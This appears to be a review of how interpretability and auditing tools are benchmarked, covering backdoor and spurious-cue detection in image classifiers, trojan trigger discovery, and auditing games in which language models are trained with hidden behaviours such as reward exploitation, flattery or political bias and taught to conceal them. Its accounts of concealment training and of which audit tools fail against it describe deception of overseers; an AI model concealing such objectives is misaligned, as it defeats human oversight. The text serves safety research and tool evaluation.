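| Fault | Networks | Guided Backprop. | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Repainted textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
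| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods made 47 of 50 possible detections on the stark anomalies. All three misses involved the network with the weakest adversarial training. These detections are of little practical use, because an ordinary accuracy test would also expose most of these networks.

On the subtle anomalies, the methods made 26 of 70 possible detections, and no method was best on all of them. Integrated Gradients caught all four spurious-cue networks but only one of the six with backdoors. Caricatures caught all six networks with backdoors but only one spurious-cue network. Using both would catch all ten but would raise more false alarms (about 15% if the two methods err independently). Caricatures had to be averaged over seven layers to catch all six backdoors, since no single layer revealed more than five.

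### Explanations of the right images

The 50 test images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, without backdoor triggers or printed class numbers. They probably included none from the missing classes either, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50 random images have about a 5% chance of including any given class.

The detection test therefore looks for differences on images where the faulty network usually behaves normally. If a backdoored network also processes those images normally, a faithful heatmap should look normal, so missing five of the six backdoors on them isn't necessarily a flaw in Integrated Gradients.

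Denain and Steinhardt's second test, localisation, avoids this problem. For each of the 14 subtle anomalies, they took 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the network behaves unusually, such as images with the trigger. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random image from the second group has a higher anomaly score than a random image from the first. Guessing gives 0.5. They treat anything from 0.4 to 0.6 as indistinguishable from chance, though the standard formula gives 0.37 to 0.63.

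Of the 154 AUROCs, 31% exceed 0.7 and 54% lie between 0.4 and 0.6. These totals count each of the seven Caricature layers as a separate method, which hides a large difference between Caricatures and heatmaps. Counting from the published values gives:

| AUROC above 0.7 | Heatmap methods | Caricature layers |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 24 of 24 | 10 of 42 |
| Other subtle anomalies | 12 of 32 | 3 of 56 |

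All four heatmap methods localise every backdoor, with AUROCs of at least 0.94. A heatmap can thus reveal a backdoor to someone who has an image with the trigger and some normal networks for comparison, but an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger would rarely have such an image.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence on prior knowledge. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and kept only networks whose prediction changed to the intended answer more than 85% of the time when the cue was added. In a study with 200 people, no method helped participants who hadn't been told about possible cues. Among those who had been told, only a method that tests for a named concept helped, and only when the cue was visible.

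They also found false alarms, in which a heatmap highlighted a cue that the network didn't use. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) reports that some methods are more prone to this than others. The anomaly score can't reveal such errors when they also appear in normal networks' heatmaps, because those heatmaps define what counts as normal.

In the localisation test, Integrated Gradients scores between 0.77 and 0.85 on the networks trained with the printed number in some images, but 0.42 on the one trained with it in all of them. This result, which Denain and Steinhardt call surprising, probably comes from the choice of ordinary images. Photographs without a number were also abnormal for a network whose training images all had one in the corner, and its accuracy on them fell sharply.

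### When is failure strong evidence?

Denain and Steinhardt say they deliberately made their tests easy. The normal networks differ only in seed, whereas real ones also vary in architecture and training settings. Half of the backdoored networks had the trigger in 30% to 50% of their training images, far more than a careful attacker would need. In the localisation test, the method only has to recognise the problematic images, while a real auditor would have to think of them first. They conclude that failing a test is strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough to the anomaly, while passing is only weak evidence in its favour.

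Suppose, for illustration, that a good tool passes an easy test 95% of the time and a poor one passes 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the tool is good by $0.95/0.60$, or about 1.6, while a failure multiplies them by $0.05/0.40$, or one eighth.

The argument requires that a good tool would almost certainly pass. Suppose the fault leaves so little trace that a good tool detects it 20% of the time and a poor one 8%, by luck. A failure then multiplies the odds that the tool is good by $0.80/0.92$, or 0.87, which barely changes them. A pass multiplies them by 2.5, so it is more informative than a failure.

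The missing-class networks may be a case like this. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that dropping a class has only a minor effect on a network's features, because most features are shared between classes. A network that has never seen a Welsh springer spaniel can still learn about ears and fur from the other dogs in ImageNet. If the features barely changed, the Caricatures were accurate in showing no difference.

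The localisation results are stronger evidence against the heatmaps, because these images did come from the missing class and the network misclassified all of them. Only 2 of 33 AUROCs exceed 0.7. But when the network classifies the spaniel as another breed, its prediction may still depend on the dog, and an accurate heatmap would then highlight the dog. The results show that heatmaps are a poor way to find this fault, but not that they misrepresent the network.

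At least one method detected every network with a backdoor or spurious cue, so these faults were detectable. The other methods' misses on those networks are therefore better evidence of insensitivity than their zero scores on missing classes, which no method detected and which may have been impossible to detect. For backdoors, this applies only to an auditor who wants warning signs from ordinary images.

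Denain and Steinhardt's rule is also about sensitivity to particular anomalies, so a method that misses a backdoor may still help detect other faults, as Integrated Gradients did with spurious cues.

### Is the distance at fault?

A method can also fail because the measure of distance between pictures doesn't reflect a real difference between them. Denain and Steinhardt repeated their tests with two other versions of LPIPS, based on the networks VGG and SqueezeNet instead of AlexNet.

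| Detections | AlexNet | VGG | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation, 6 backdoors | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, 6 backdoors | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Caricatures, 6 backdoors | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Guided Backpropagation, 3 missing classes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, 4 spurious cues | 4 | 4 | 4 |

They describe the results as robust, and the overall pattern is, since stark anomalies remain easy and missing classes remain hard. But on backdoors, Guided Backpropagation ranks second of the five methods with AlexNet and SqueezeNet but ties for last with VGG. Since all three distances are versions of LPIPS, they may also all miss the same differences.

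Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, make this objection to the 2022 study of unknown cues, which compared heatmaps with a different image similarity score. They built ideal heatmaps and random ones that contain no information. On images with the cue, the ideal heatmaps highlight only the cue for a faulty network and only the object for a clean one. The similarity between heatmaps from faulty and clean networks was still 0.990 for the ideal method, compared with 0.996 for the random one, so the score barely distinguished the two methods.

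They instead trained a classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty network. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks and kept 30 of each for testing. Across three cues in simple synthetic images, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of real heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing. So the heatmaps contained information about the fault, often in a form that people can't see.

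This weakens any claim that heatmaps contain no trace of an unknown cue, but it doesn't make them useful to an auditor. The classifier learned from many networks with the same known fault, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have such networks. The anomaly score avoids part of the problem because it divides by the variation among normal networks, which gives it a natural baseline of 1, but dividing can't recover a difference that the distance missed. Training a classifier on explanations from Denain and Steinhardt's networks would show whether the zeros arise because the explanations contain no trace of the fault or because the distance misses it. That would take far more than three networks with missing classes.

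### Finding the trigger

Identifying a fault is more useful than detecting that one exists. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether interpretability tools help people discover a fault's trigger. They planted 12 trojans (another word for backdoors) in a ResNet-50. Four are triggered by a pasted patch such as a smiley emoji, four by a certain image style, and four by an ordinary object such as a fork, which often makes the network label the image as a cicada.

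The first test used images that already contained the patch, an advantage that an auditor would rarely have. It scored 16 heatmap methods by the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's true location. The baseline was an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Most methods did not clearly beat it. Five did modestly better on average, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

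This is consistent with the near-perfect localisation of backdoors in the earlier study, where a method only had to produce a heatmap that differed from those of 12 normal networks. Here it had to locate the patch without any normal networks for comparison. An edge detector could never pass the earlier test, because it gives the same output for every network. But an engineer with a single suspect network would learn little from a heatmap that locates the patch no better than an edge detector does.

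Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that generate pictures of possible triggers without needing an image that contains the trigger. They asked 1,000 people to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best single tools, participants were right less than half the time on average, and no tool worked for the style trojans. Participants did best when they saw the pictures from all nine tools, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

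Casper and colleagues are more cautious than Denain and Steinhardt about what a failure means. They doubt that failing their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool, because they used only 12 trojans and the result may depend on how they designed the survey. But they point out that trojans create unusually strong links between trigger and answer, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real bug. That makes a failure more worrying, provided the survey gave the tools a fair chance.

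## Do tests on planted behaviours predict how tools do on real language model behaviour?

Participants in the trojan survey picked the trigger from eight options, but someone auditing a language model has no such list. Language models can also misbehave in far more ways than image classifiers. Auditing games test tools under these harder conditions. Researchers train a hidden behaviour into a language model, and an auditor (a person, a team or an AI agent) who wasn't told what it is tries to find it. A tool gives uplift if auditors succeed more often with it than without it.

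Researchers call a model trained to have a planted behaviour a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Findings in mice often fail to hold in people. Likewise, a tool that finds planted behaviours may not help with the behaviours developers need to find, which arise in ordinary training.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in which they trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). But four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

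### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues built a game that an AI agent can repeat thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give researchers from the AI company Anthropic nothing but praise.

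Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations in which an assistant shows it, and the other half from documents that describe it, such as reports of fictional tests. Both kinds of model often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. In the mild version, the models learned to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The strong version also penalised answers that revealed it.

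The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model being tested, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. With that many guesses, the auditor could name flattery without having seen any, but it also gets ten in the set-up without an extra tool. Each model was audited 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 audits.

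Seven of the tools need only the model's text. For example, prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a text outside the chat format. Each of these three has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes many different prompts and returns all the answers at once.

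The other five tools work on activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it writes, to see how the text changes. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The agent could also use a sparse autoencoder or a second kind of steering.

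| What the agent has besides chat | Behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The five activation tools helped in only one of the four groups of models. On models trained on documents and given mild concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same concealment training. With strong concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained models.

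Even the one success may partly reflect tuning, because the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and six of those belong to the group where the activation tools helped. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the other six belong to the group where the tools made little difference. But the main example in favour of sparse autoencoders is also one of these 12, a document model that argues against AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

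Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the agents kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these false leads.

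The gap suggests that some tools would do better with a more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5. It also means that the score measures the tool and agent together, so a low score is weak evidence that the tool's output contains nothing useful.

How the researchers trained the models mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for document models with mild concealment training and 22.2% for conversation models with strong concealment training. In the second group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark containing only the first group would have made several of these tools look useful.

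### Traces of narrow training

A planted behaviour might be easy to find because most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which an existing model trains on a small dataset about one behaviour. Developers usually teach a model thousands of things at once. In 2025 Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves easily readable traces in the difference between a model's activations before and after it. Adding a multiple of the average difference back into the model was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

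Traces of a planted behaviour appear in a model's activations even when the conversation has nothing to do with that behaviour. For example, a model that has learned false facts about cakes might have activations related to baking while it writes a poem about rain. This gives an auditor a strong clue, even if they don't understand how the model works. A behaviour that developed over long and varied training might leave no such clue.

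Minder and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated data into the training set reliably weakened the traces, even with one part unrelated data to ten parts about the behaviour. This suggested an easy way to make model organisms more realistic.

### The model organism lottery

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much a tool's score depends on the way researchers plant a behaviour. They used three harmless behaviours. One model gives false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F. Another favours Italian dishes in conversations about food, and a third mentions submarines in military discussions.

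They planted each behaviour by seven methods. Three were training on conversations, training on documents, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one answer in a pair to the other. Three more repeated these with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. All six start from a finished model, as narrow fine-tuning usually does.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion parameters, has public training data, so the researchers could repeat one of its original training stages with some examples changed or added. These made up less than 2.5% of the 378,301 preference pairs, so the model picked up its behaviour while learning many other things.

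The researchers trained 42 models, one for each combination of three behaviours, seven methods and two base models (OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 3, each with a billion parameters). Another 14 are OLMo cake models retrained with the training data in a different order, and 5 are submarine models retrained on newly generated data, for a total of 61. The researchers also trained 96 "students", each of which learned a behaviour only by imitating the answers of a "teacher" model built on a different base model.

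A model that mentions submarines in every answer is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally. To keep this from explaining differences in detection between models, the researchers adjusted the training until the models in each family had similar quirk expression rates (QER), the share of answers to relevant prompts that show the behaviour. Most were within 6 percentage points of the integrated model. For OLMo, the rates were about 23% to 31% for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. Outside the relevant topics, the trained models hardly ever showed the behaviour.

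Large differences remained. The next table gives the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The researchers applied the lens to the difference between each model's activations and those of the model it came from, then added up the probabilities of submarine-related words.

| Training method | QER (%) | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5 | 0.095 |
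| DPO, unmixed | 74.9 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2 | 0.687 |

The highest value is 20 times the lowest. The model that mentions submarines most often is the hardest to read, so the frequency of the behaviour can't explain the order. The table leaves out the document models because an AI investigator could often guess their behaviour from ordinary answers, without any tool.

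### Students, rankings and dilution

Activation oracles gave equally uneven results. The oracle described activation differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. An AI investigator that didn't know the behaviour then tried to name it from those descriptions.

| Models | Behaviour identified (%) |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1 |
| Integrated DPO models only | 10.8 |
| All students of trained models | 16.3 |
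| Students of conversation models | 28.9 |
| Students of document models | 21.7 |
| Students of DPO models | 5.6 |

The figure for DPO students is barely distinguishable from failure. When the researchers had each judge score models with a different behaviour, so that any match was a mistake, the estimated error rate reached 6.4% in one of the two layers they used and was zero in the other. The percentages in the table also somewhat overstate performance, because they use whichever layer gave the better result for each model, and an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't choose the layer this way.

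Szablewski and colleagues suggest that many model organisms are easy to read because they were fine-tuned on text in an unnatural style. This would not apply to a student, which learns from answers in its teacher's ordinary style. They haven't tested the explanation directly, but it fits the large drop from teachers to students with similar QER.

The integrated models may also score low because of what they are compared with. They were trained from an earlier version of OLMo and are compared with that version, so the activation difference includes everything the model learned in that training stage, and the submarine behaviour is only a small part of that. This is acceptable if the aim is realism, since a company comparing two versions of its model would have the same problem. But it means the behaviour may be hard to find even if it isn't stored in an unusual way.

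Apart from the integrated method, which often gave low scores, no training method was consistently easy or hard to read. A method that made one behaviour obvious could hide another, and the rankings sometimes changed when the researchers switched from OLMo to Gemma. AuditBench's finding that models trained on documents are easier to audit than models trained on conversations may therefore not hold generally. AuditBench also didn't match its models by how often they showed the behaviour, so part of the difference could come from some models showing it more often than others.

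Diluting the training data was no more reliable. In eight comparisons on OLMo, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the activation oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable decrease with a tenth as much unrelated data. The researchers discovered only after the experiments that about 36% of the source of unrelated data for the conversation and DPO models was duplicates, which complicates the results.

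Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the results. When the researchers changed the order of the training data for the cake models, most scores hardly changed. But activation tools already do poorly on the cake models, so their scores had little room to fall.

The models are tiny by current standards, and the three behaviours are simple and harmless. A larger model that deliberately deceives its users might store that behaviour differently. The integrated method also changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier to be even harder to detect, but didn't test this.

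Still, if a tool's success depends this much on how researchers planted the same behaviour, its score on one set of model organisms is weak evidence of how it will score on another, and even weaker evidence of how it will do on behaviour that nobody planted.

### Testing explanations of natural behaviour

The obvious alternative is to test tools on behaviours that models already have. But then nobody knows the right answer in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, get around this by changing a prompt and measuring what happens. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, has four steps:

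1. Run a language model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Have an AI agent pick out surprising behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
3. Have the agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collect 30 new answers for each edit, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have AI judges check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

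In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum, with parameters max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so with the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names evidently caused the mistake.

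Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They discard everything in between. With 30 answers before and after the edit, the standard error of the measured change is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30} + \frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

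or 13 points. The wide gap between the thresholds therefore keeps most borderline cases from getting the wrong label. The false claims aren't easy to dismiss either, because they come from edits that the agent had considered promising enough to try.

The test is whether a tool helps another AI agent tell the true claims from the false ones. In the main experiment this agent was Claude Opus 4.8, which read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had nothing else in the baseline condition, but in each of the others it could also use one tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which write a free-form description of an activation.

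The researchers filtered out vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't repeat, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. The table gives each agent's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
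| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Gemini did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone, and it did considerably worse with two of them. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and for the full, unfiltered set of 4,433 Gemma claims. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did having another AI model search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

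Karvonen was also first author of the paper that introduced activation oracles, and his three co-authors helped develop both the oracles and natural-language autoencoders. They had no obvious reason to want this result, and they probably didn't get it by using the tools carelessly.

### Why did the tools not help?

The agents did pay attention to the tools. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit has no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

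In one example, a tool misled the agent using it. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for an unrelated function. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

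The tools' descriptions usually covered both the behaviour and whatever the edit would change, but hardly ever connected them. The researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found explicit statements that one caused the other for 3 of them (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the estimates of an agent that had read the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

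Perhaps no tool could have helped, because everything that can be predicted can already be predicted from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues say they don't know the highest possible score, but a second experiment suggests there was some room for improvement. They trained Qwen3 to judge 36,824 claims about its own behaviour, a task they call counterfactual prediction. On new, unfiltered claims, it did slightly better than Opus 4.8, by 0.015 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.027). After similar training, a Qwen model about 50 times larger did better than Opus by 0.033.

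The trained models seem to have done this by learning general patterns in the target model's behaviour, rather than by examining their own internal workings. When the researchers trained both Qwen3 and a Llama model of the same size on claims about Qwen3, Llama predicted Qwen3's behaviour as well as Qwen3 did, and the same held with the roles reversed. A tool can therefore predict edits well without any information from activations, so a positive result on this test wouldn't show that it had described the model's internal workings correctly.

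### Do the tools fail, or does the test ask the wrong question?

These results may mean that activation tools work on planted behaviours and fail on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues give a plausible reason. A planted behaviour can appear in the activations as a topic that is missing from the conversation, so an auditor only has to notice what doesn't belong. The natural behaviours in CHIVE depend on something in the prompt, such as the word "max", which an auditor would expect to find in the activations anyway.

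But CHIVE also differs from an auditing game in its task. The auditor in a game has to name an unknown behaviour, whereas the agent in CHIVE already knows the behaviour and has to judge whether a proposed change would affect it. The tools show which concepts are present, which isn't enough to tell whether one causes another. If this explains the poor results, the tools might do just as badly on the same task with planted behaviours. Nobody has published that comparison with these tools, so we can't yet separate the effect of using natural behaviours from the effect of changing the task.

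The contrast between the two kinds of test is also smaller than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They write that the same kinds of tools clearly helped in earlier auditing games, including AuditBench. In AuditBench, however, sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models, and activation tools as a whole lowered the success rate on models with strong concealment training. The best results came from tools that only prompt the model. Activation tools' weak results on planted behaviours in the harder model organisms were therefore a fair guide to their results on natural behaviours, while results on the easy model organisms were misleading.

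The second reading fits the details of CHIVE better, particularly the near absence of causal statements. The result still counts partly against the tools, because people often want an explanation in order to learn what would have changed a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. Their result doesn't apply to methods that intervene on activations, such as steering, which they excluded because intervening comes close to running the experiment that the agent is supposed to predict.

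Language models can sometimes guess the cause of a strange behaviour from a description of it. This weakens one possible defence of activation tools, that they are for suggesting explanations which people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models. Both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, four cases are few, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have hinted at them by accident.

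A harder objection is that the questions in CHIVE don't require a tool, since anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and see how the behaviour changes. The researchers accept this, but they use CHIVE as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. They consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones. How bad a sign it is depends on the auditor's question. CHIVE provides little evidence about how well the tools can show whether the model recognised the test, because that is a question about which concepts are present. Whether that recognition changed the model's behaviour is a causal question, like the ones on which the tools gave no uplift.

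## How should a benchmark be built to find where a tool fails?

Developers who check a model with an interpretability tool usually hope to find nothing wrong. How reassuring that result is depends on how often the tool detects the kind of fault they fear, which an average benchmark score doesn't show.

Suppose one model in ten has a fault, and a tool raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. It detects 90% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones. If the possible fault is obvious, the absence of an alarm lowers its probability from 10% to 1.2%. If the fault is subtle, the probability falls only to 8.6%. A developer who knew only the average detection rate, 55%, would calculate 5%, which is too high for obvious faults and too low for subtle ones. A ranking by average detection rate would also place this tool level with one that detects 55% of both kinds.

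A more useful benchmark would show which faults a tool misses and how large a fault has to be before the tool notices it.

### Grade the cases and match them

For each kind of fault, the benchmark should include cases ranging from obvious to subtle, so that researchers can report how subtle a fault must be before a tool misses it. Denain and Steinhardt included a short series like this, in which four of their adversarially trained networks differed in how far the training images could be altered, with limits of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5. Integrated Gradients and Caricatures detected all four. The other three methods missed only the network at 0.01, so they start to fail somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. This estimate is rough because there was only one network at each level.

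It is safer to plot how well a tool detects a flaw against the measured change in the model's behaviour than against the strength of the flaw set in training, which is not always a good scale. When every training image had its class number printed in the corner, accuracy on ordinary images fell sharply, but when a smaller share of images had the number, the drop nearly disappeared. The change in behaviour could instead be measured as the accuracy lost on images with a misleading number.

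Each behaviour should also be trained into models by several methods, since the method can change how easily tools detect it. The source of the training data matters too. Szablewski and colleagues retrained some of their submarine models on newly generated examples and found them generally harder to read than the originals, although both sets mentioned submarines about equally often. They advise against drawing conclusions from any single model.

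They also recommend distilled students as hard cases that take few resources to make. Activation oracles had an average success rate of 6.0% in identifying the behaviour in students whose teachers had learned it by DPO after normal training, compared with 10.8% in the integrated models. The integrated submarine model based on OLMo needed 385,283 training examples, while a teacher trained by unmixed DPO needed 368.

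Comparisons between construction methods are fair only if the models show the behaviour equally often. Checking this takes many prompts. Szablewski and colleagues used 435 per model. For a behaviour with a rate near 30%, that left the difference between two models uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, so their matching tolerance of 6 points was about as strict as the data allowed. Reducing the uncertainty to 3 points would take roughly 1,800 prompts per model. The benchmark should also report the rate before training, because Gemma already mentioned submarines in 15% of its military answers before it was trained to do so.

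Szablewski and colleagues suggest training each behaviour at several matched rates. This would combine grading with matching and show how much a tool's success depends on the behaviour being frequent.

### What would a useless tool score?

Every benchmark needs a condition without the tool. AuditBench had one, which showed that some tools made the auditor less successful. A benchmark also needs a noise floor, the score a tool can get when there is nothing to find. Szablewski and colleagues estimated theirs by applying each behaviour's judge to models with a different behaviour.

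The sparse autoencoder results show why scores need to be compared with a floor. Each score was the share of active features whose labels related to the planted behaviour. The best Italian-food model scored 0.070 against a floor of 0.075, and the best submarine model scored 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. The submarine model was the only one of the twelve to score above its floor, so only its score counts as a signal.

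A floor based on few control scores is unreliable. Each of these floors was based on seven scores, and some were above all seven while others were below several of them. Control scores can also expose a bad test item. Almost all the false matches for activation oracles came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

If a benchmark compares many tools, its floor should account for the chance that the best one scored well by luck. *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences*, a study that compares computer models with recordings of brain activity, sets its floor by shuffling the brain data 100 times and taking the highest score that any model gets.

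Scoring above the minimum baseline is still only a modest result. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) point out that even very different representations tend to correlate positively, because physically similar images are similar in nearly all of them. They therefore recommend comparing each model with its rivals and with the best score it could have reached.

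### What is the best score a tool could reach?

Neuroscientists call the best score a model could get on noisy data the noise ceiling. They show the same pictures to several people, record their brain activity, and make a table for each person showing how differently their brain responds to each pair of pictures. They then check how well a computational model predicts these tables. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because the recordings are noisy and people differ.

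In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) estimate upper and lower bounds on the ceiling. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's table with the average of all the tables, which is too generous because the average includes that person's own noise. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* uses the lower bound for brain scans of people listening to sounds.

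If the best model falls short of the ceiling, Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model. If the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, the experiment needs better data.

In a benchmark for similarity measures, much of the noise is in the accuracies, and splitting the test questions in half gives an estimate of it. If the accuracy gaps from the two halves correlate at $r_h$, the highest correlation any measure can expect with the full set is about

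$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,r_h}{1 + r_h}}$$

With $r_h = 0.6$ the ceiling is 0.87, and with $r_h = 0.1$ it is 0.43.

For some of the 2021 challenge sets, this noise can't explain the failure. On altered-contrast images, for example, the ResNets' accuracies ranged from about 40% to 65%. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of at most 0.5 points, so the ceiling is above 0.99.

A second limit is that the activations may contain little information about the functionality being tested, which is harder to estimate. One could train a predictor on the activations of some networks and test it on others. If it succeeds, the information is there and a better measure might use it. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, since a different predictor might have worked.

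### Hidden cases and natural cases

To limit tuning, Štefánik and colleagues plan to run contest entries on 30 unpublished problems, using their own servers without internet access, and to cap the number of submissions. But their leaderboard will show results on these problems in real time, so contestants can still learn from each attempt. It would be safer to base the leaderboard on some of the problems and use the rest only once, at the end. A benchmark with planted behaviours could also keep one way of building its models secret, to check whether a tool works on kinds of model its developers have never seen.

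The contest's cases are natural in the sense that nobody trained the models to rely on shortcuts. The organisers leave out cases without a clear result, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases, where a tool may well start to fail. Those cases could go into a separate group, labelled with how often the model failed.

Natural and planted cases should involve the same task. Otherwise a difference in scores could come from the task. This problem makes it hard to compare CHIVE with auditing games.

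The test conditions should also match those users will have. The tools that Szablewski and colleagues tested generally did better when they could compare a model with an earlier version, and having that comparison changed which training methods looked easy to read. For new models with no suitable comparison, Denain and Steinhardt suggest looking for departures from a written specification instead of differences from normal networks.

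### How many models does it take?

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the effect is real. To detect a correlation $r$ at the 5% level with 80% power, a benchmark needs about

$$n \approx 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2$$

independent models. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True correlation | Models needed | Power with 100 models |
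|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 86% |
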